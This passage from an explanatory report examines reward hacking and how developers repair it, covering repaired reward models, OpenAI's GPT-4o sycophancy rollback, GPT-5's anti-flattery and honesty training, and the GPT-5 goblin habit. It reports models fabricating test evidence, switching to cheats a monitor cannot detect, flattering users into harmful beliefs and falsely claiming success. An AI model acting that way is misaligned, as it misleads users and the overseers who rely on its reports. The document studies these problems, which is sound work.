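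Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that collecting hacked examples requires some idea of what the hacking looks like. This is a particular problem for deception, because a lie that fools the raters also looks like a good answer to anyone collecting examples. To label such lies, developers would need another way to check the truth, such as logs or test results.

### New flaws after retraining

An agent that trains on an edited reward may exploit a different flaw. Suppose the evidence feature in the repair example responds to anything that looks like test results, including invented ones. After designers remove assurance, an honest report of failure still scores 5, but a report with enough invented results to give the evidence feature an activation of 3.5 scores 2 × 3.5 + 1 = 8. The assistant may then switch from reassuring users to fabricating evidence. In the arithmetic puzzles, a model similarly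 switched from a penalised cheat to one that the monitor could not detect.

Reward models have many other weaknesses for an agent to find. In one example from *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, a reward model preferred the correct answer about the Declaration of Independence. It switched to the wrong answer when the researchers added a sentence to the wrong answer calling it helpful and safe, and added a warning to the correct one.

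Neither Song and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues trained an agent on their corrected scores, so their results don't show what an agent would learn to exploit. Chen and colleagues did train agents, but they edited the reward only for length. Beigi and colleagues found that every repaired model still earned some proxy reward that did not reflect true quality, with an excess between 0.41 and 0.71. They do not report searching the repaired models again for harmful features, so it is unclear whether the excess came from features they had missed or from new strategies.

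The reconstructed reward may also become less reliable as the agent changes. The reward network learned from answers by the original and trained models, so its scores for very different answers are guesses. A penalty keeps the repaired model close to the trained one, which reduces this risk but limits how much of the old behaviour retraining can remove. Designers who want a larger change would have to collect new answers and repeat the search as training proceeds.

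## Two reward signals withdrawn at OpenAI: flattery in GPT-4o and goblins in GPT-5

A company that runs a commercial chatbot can rarely test the removal of a reward as carefully as a laboratory can, because it changes many things at once and has to repair the product while people are using it. OpenAI has published detailed accounts of two such repairs. In April 2025, ChatGPT began to flatter its users after an update that, among other changes, added a reward based on their ratings. A year later, OpenAI traced increasingly frequent mentions of goblins in ChatGPT's answers to a reward for a playful personality.

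Neither the flattery nor the goblin metaphors are a clear case of deception. A chatbot that praises a bad idea can leave the user with a false belief, but OpenAI did not report testing whether the model had judged the idea to be bad, and a metaphor about goblins does not mislead anyone. In both cases, however, OpenAI blamed the unwanted behaviour at least partly on a reward component, and what it withdrew included that component.

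### A reward from users' ratings

In April 2025, GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI trained each update to it on examples of good answers, then by reinforcement learning with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the 25 April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

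The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea had potential. That example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

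OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It has not published the signals or their weights, but a reward can lose influence even if nobody alters it, because training compares answers by their total reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary reward gives a candid answer 1 point more than a flattering one. The users' ratings then give the flattering answer an extra 0.6 points, and two other changes give it 0.3 each. The candid answer still earns more with any one or two of these changes, but with all three the flattering answer leads by 0.2.

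This would explain why each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, and it also makes it hard to name a single cause. In the example, removing any one of the three changes would make the candid answer rank first again. So if an experiment had removed only the ratings and the flattery had disappeared, that would not have shown that the ratings alone were responsible. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment. It added that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

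Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had put too much weight on the conversations users liked. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the incident, likewise attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. But it also described thumbs ratings as one of the ways OpenAI taught its models, so earlier versions may also have learned from them in some other form.

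### Why the tests favoured the update

Before a release, OpenAI tests a model offline on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, conversation and general usefulness. The update generally did well on these tests. OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on a release tracked it. The safety tests that could block a release mainly covered direct harm by malicious users.

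OpenAI also ran A/B tests, comparing the reactions of a small number of users who try the new version with those of other users. The company looks at thumbs ratings, which of two answers people prefer and how much they use the product. These measures are close to what the new reward measured, so a model trained to earn thumbs-ups should do well when the test also counts them, whether or not its answers have improved.

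OpenAI released a version known internally as HH, which stood out among a handful of candidates. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

After talking to the model, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and, according to three employees, set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI released the model because users had liked it, a decision the company now considers wrong.

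### What the rollback gave up

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday, it tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback removed the new reward along with everything else in the update. OpenAI has not reported training a version that left out only the ratings, so their separate effect remains unknown.

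The rollback made ChatGPT worse by the measures used in the A/B tests, since users had preferred the new version. Neither account gives the size of that preference. Some of it was presumably for flattery, so losing that part did no real harm. The tests also recorded quick reactions from a small group. OpenAI's most vocal users complained immediately after the full release.

Ratings can also miss serious harm, because a person who enjoys an agreeable conversation may well rate it highly even when it reinforces a delusion. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH was in use for only a few days and the investigation covers a much longer period, so these cases do not measure the harm the update caused.

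Going back further would have more clearly reduced performance. The restored version, called GG, dated from late March and was itself sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because it had improved at mathematics, science and coding. The company therefore accepted some flattery to keep those gains. GG's sycophancy also suggests that the reward added in April was not the only cause.

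OpenAI said it would revise how it collected and used feedback to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This was a redesign of the reward, and OpenAI did not promise to stop training on users' ratings. Deleting the ratings would have discarded useful information, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Keeping only the thumbs-downs would not fully solve the problem either, since users can also give one to an honest answer they dislike.

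### Training GPT-5 against flattery

For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI added a reward signal that in effect penalized flattery. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI collected the model's responses to realistic conversations, scored each for sycophancy and used the scores in training.

On a fixed set of test conversations, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic responses from the fast model were 69 per cent less common among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying users. OpenAI reported these figures itself and called the second set preliminary. If similar graders scored the answers in training and in testing, the figures may overstate the improvement, as may those for the house-selling task.

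The penalty did not visibly harm factual accuracy. GPT-5's fast model answered 46 per cent of short factual questions correctly without web access, compared with 44 per cent for GPT-4o. But GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, which could have hidden a loss of accuracy caused by the penalty.

Some users found the new model colder and said they felt they had lost a friend. In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. This suggests a commercial cost, though other differences between the models could also explain the complaints.

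To discourage false claims of success, OpenAI gave GPT-5's reasoning model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, for instance because a tool was broken, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not finish. The table compares how often this model and its predecessor, o3, gave deceptive answers in three tests. OpenAI counts an answer as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, whether or not the model intended to mislead.

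| Test | o3 | GPT-5 reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

The declines are large, but the two models also differ in other ways, and OpenAI did not publish results for a version of GPT-5 trained without this reward.

### Measurements outside OpenAI

Outside researchers have not found a general decline in sycophancy. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared many language models by release date and found, among other things, that every model offered more considerations for a user's view than against it. Sycophancy has risen slightly since 2024, but the trend is too weak to distinguish from chance (p = 0.136). About 65 per cent of the models were less sycophantic than the study's standard chatbots, which ran on GPT-4o and GPT-5.2.

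That comparison averages the two OpenAI models, so it cannot confirm or refute the improvement OpenAI reported between GPT-4o and GPT-5. One company's product could also improve greatly while the trend across the industry stayed flat.

Test results can also depend on how researchers access a model. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) tested four models, including ChatGPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the same 1,000 prompts through both the chat interface and the programming interface that developers use. One test describes a personal conflict twice, once from each side, and counts a model as sycophantic if it tells both narrators they are in the right. Sycophancy differed between the two interfaces, so tests run through the programming interface may not reflect what ChatGPT's users see.

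A model can also flatter far more on some subjects than its average rate suggests. The developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's figures for its own model, Claude, which showed sycophantic behaviour in 38 per cent of conversations about spirituality and 25 per cent of those about relationships. Anthropic described these two subjects as exceptions. A company could lower its overall rate and still leave the problem in the conversations where people most want advice.

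### Goblins and the Nerdy personality

OpenAI had also responded to the 2025 incident by promising users a choice of personalities, and training for that feature produced the next unwanted habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures as metaphors. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) reprinted examples that users had collected, such as "sensible little goblin" and "because ovens are filthy little goblins".

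The first investigation began in November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" in a few answers asked the team to include the word. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The increase did not look especially alarming, because a single mention of a goblin in an answer is harmless.

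The numbers rose much further with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that most of the goblins came from the "Nerdy" personality, an optional setting whose instructions asked for playful language and enthusiasm about knowledge. It produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin". The remaining third were spread across the other 97.5 per cent of responses, so the Nerdy personality averaged about 78 times as many mentions per response.

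The instructions to be playful could explain some of this, but not easily why goblins became more common with successive models. OpenAI suspected that a reward was amplifying the habit.

### Comparing outputs with and without the word

OpenAI's researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to search through answers that a model had produced during reinforcement learning. For each task, they separated the answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" from those that did not, and compared the scores that each reward signal had given to the two groups:

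uplift = average score with the word − average score without it

Suppose that three signals gave the following average scores to answers to one task. The numbers are invented.

| Reward signal | With "goblin" | Without | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.70 | 0.71 | −0.01 |
| Safety | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Nerdy style | 0.80 | 0.60 | +0.20 |

OpenAI's audit points to the style reward. The reward for the Nerdy personality gave answers with creature words a higher score in 76.2 per cent of the datasets, and it immediately stood out from the other signals. The audit compared answers to the same task, which matters because some tasks lead to more mentions of goblins than others and may also earn higher or lower scores.

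This method is simpler than searching inside a reward model for harmful features. It needs only a record of the answers and a separate score from each reward signal, and it identifies a component that developers can delete. But developers have to know what to look for, and flattery and lies are harder to find than the word "goblin" because finding them requires a judgement about each answer rather than a quick text search.

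The comparison also doesn't show which feature of the answers the reward favoured. Answers with goblins were probably more playful in other ways, and that playfulness may have raised their scores. A stricter test would replace "goblin" with an ordinary word, leave the rest unchanged and score the answer again, much as Sun and colleagues did for formatting.

OpenAI's decision depended little on whether the reward favoured the word or the playful style around it, because training with that reward made goblins more common either way. The difference would matter to a developer who wanted to keep the style, because they would need to know why the reward preferred the word before they could remove that preference. The figure of 76.2 per cent is a share of datasets, so it does not show how large the uplift was in each one.

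### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but the same network produces every personality, so a change that makes goblins more likely in one can affect the others. The researchers measured how often the model mentioned goblins throughout training, with and without the instructions, and both rates grew by nearly the same proportion.

Mentions of goblins can grow by the same proportion in every personality and remain concentrated in one. Suppose that goblins start in 1 of every 100 Nerdy answers and 1 of every 10,000 other answers, and that training quadruples both rates. The habit has then spread to ordinary conversations, where goblins appear in 4 of every 10,000 answers. But if the Nerdy personality produces 2.5 per cent of all answers, it accounts for about 72 per cent of the goblins both before and after training.

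*Who Put Goblins into GPT-5.5?* (2026), a personal blog post, reports figures that fit this explanation less well. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, use of "goblin" rose by 3,881 per cent in the Nerdy personality but fell by 3 per cent in the default one. If these figures are right, the released models show little of the spread beyond the Nerdy personality that OpenAI saw in its training samples. GPT-5.5 is better evidence of that spread, because it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never offered a Nerdy personality with it.

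Reused training data probably helped to carry the habit into the new model. OpenAI describes a feedback loop:

1. Training rewards playful answers, some of which mention goblins.
2. The model mentions goblins more often.
3. Developers use some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
4. The model trained on these examples learns to imitate them, including the goblins.

Once training examples contain the habit, it can persist without the reward. If 2 per cent of the examples mention goblins, a model that imitates them perfectly will mention goblins in 2 per cent of its answers, even if it was never rewarded for doing so. Its answers may then become training examples for the next model.

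OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", along with similar uses of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. A model that had never received the reward could therefore learn the habit from this data. The film-trailer agent kept making extra tool calls after its process reward had faded to zero, but that habit remained in one model.

### Removing the signal, the data and the words

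OpenAI had to act in several places because no single measure reached the whole loop.

| Measure | What it addresses | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Retiring the Nerdy personality | The setting in which most goblins appeared | Goblins in other conversations |
| Removing the reward signal | Further reinforcement | Examples already collected |
| Filtering the training data | Imitation by later models | Habits in models already trained |
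| Adding an instruction to Codex | Goblins in that product | The habit in the model itself |

OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions from GPT-5.4's reasoning version fell. The retirement can explain most of that drop without any change in the model. If the personality produced two thirds of the mentions, moving its users to another setting would remove most of them, even if the model behaved the same as before in every setting.

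The company also removed the reward signal from training and filtered out examples with creature words. Most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate, and filtering out every animal word would have removed useful examples about biology. Filtering only for "goblin" would have missed unwanted mentions of other creatures, such as raccoons.

These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested the model in Codex, so the company added an instruction. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the instruction forbids mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures unless they are unambiguously relevant to the user's request. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the goblins back. An instruction is quick to add,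 but according to the GPT-5 system card, system prompts have less effect on a model's answers than further training does.

OpenAI reported no loss of performance from any of these measures, but it published no comparison of models trained with and without the reward. Any loss in mathematics or coding was probably small, since the reward was meant to encourage a conversational style. Removing it was easier because OpenAI had already dropped the Nerdy personality that the reward was meant to improve. Users who liked that personality lost it, and keeping it would have required a new reward for playful answers and a check that this reward did not favour another verbal tic.

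The April 2026 account explains how OpenAI tried to break the feedback loop, but it gives no rate of goblin mentions for a model trained entirely after the reward and the affected examples were removed. It therefore does not yet establish that the mentions did not return.
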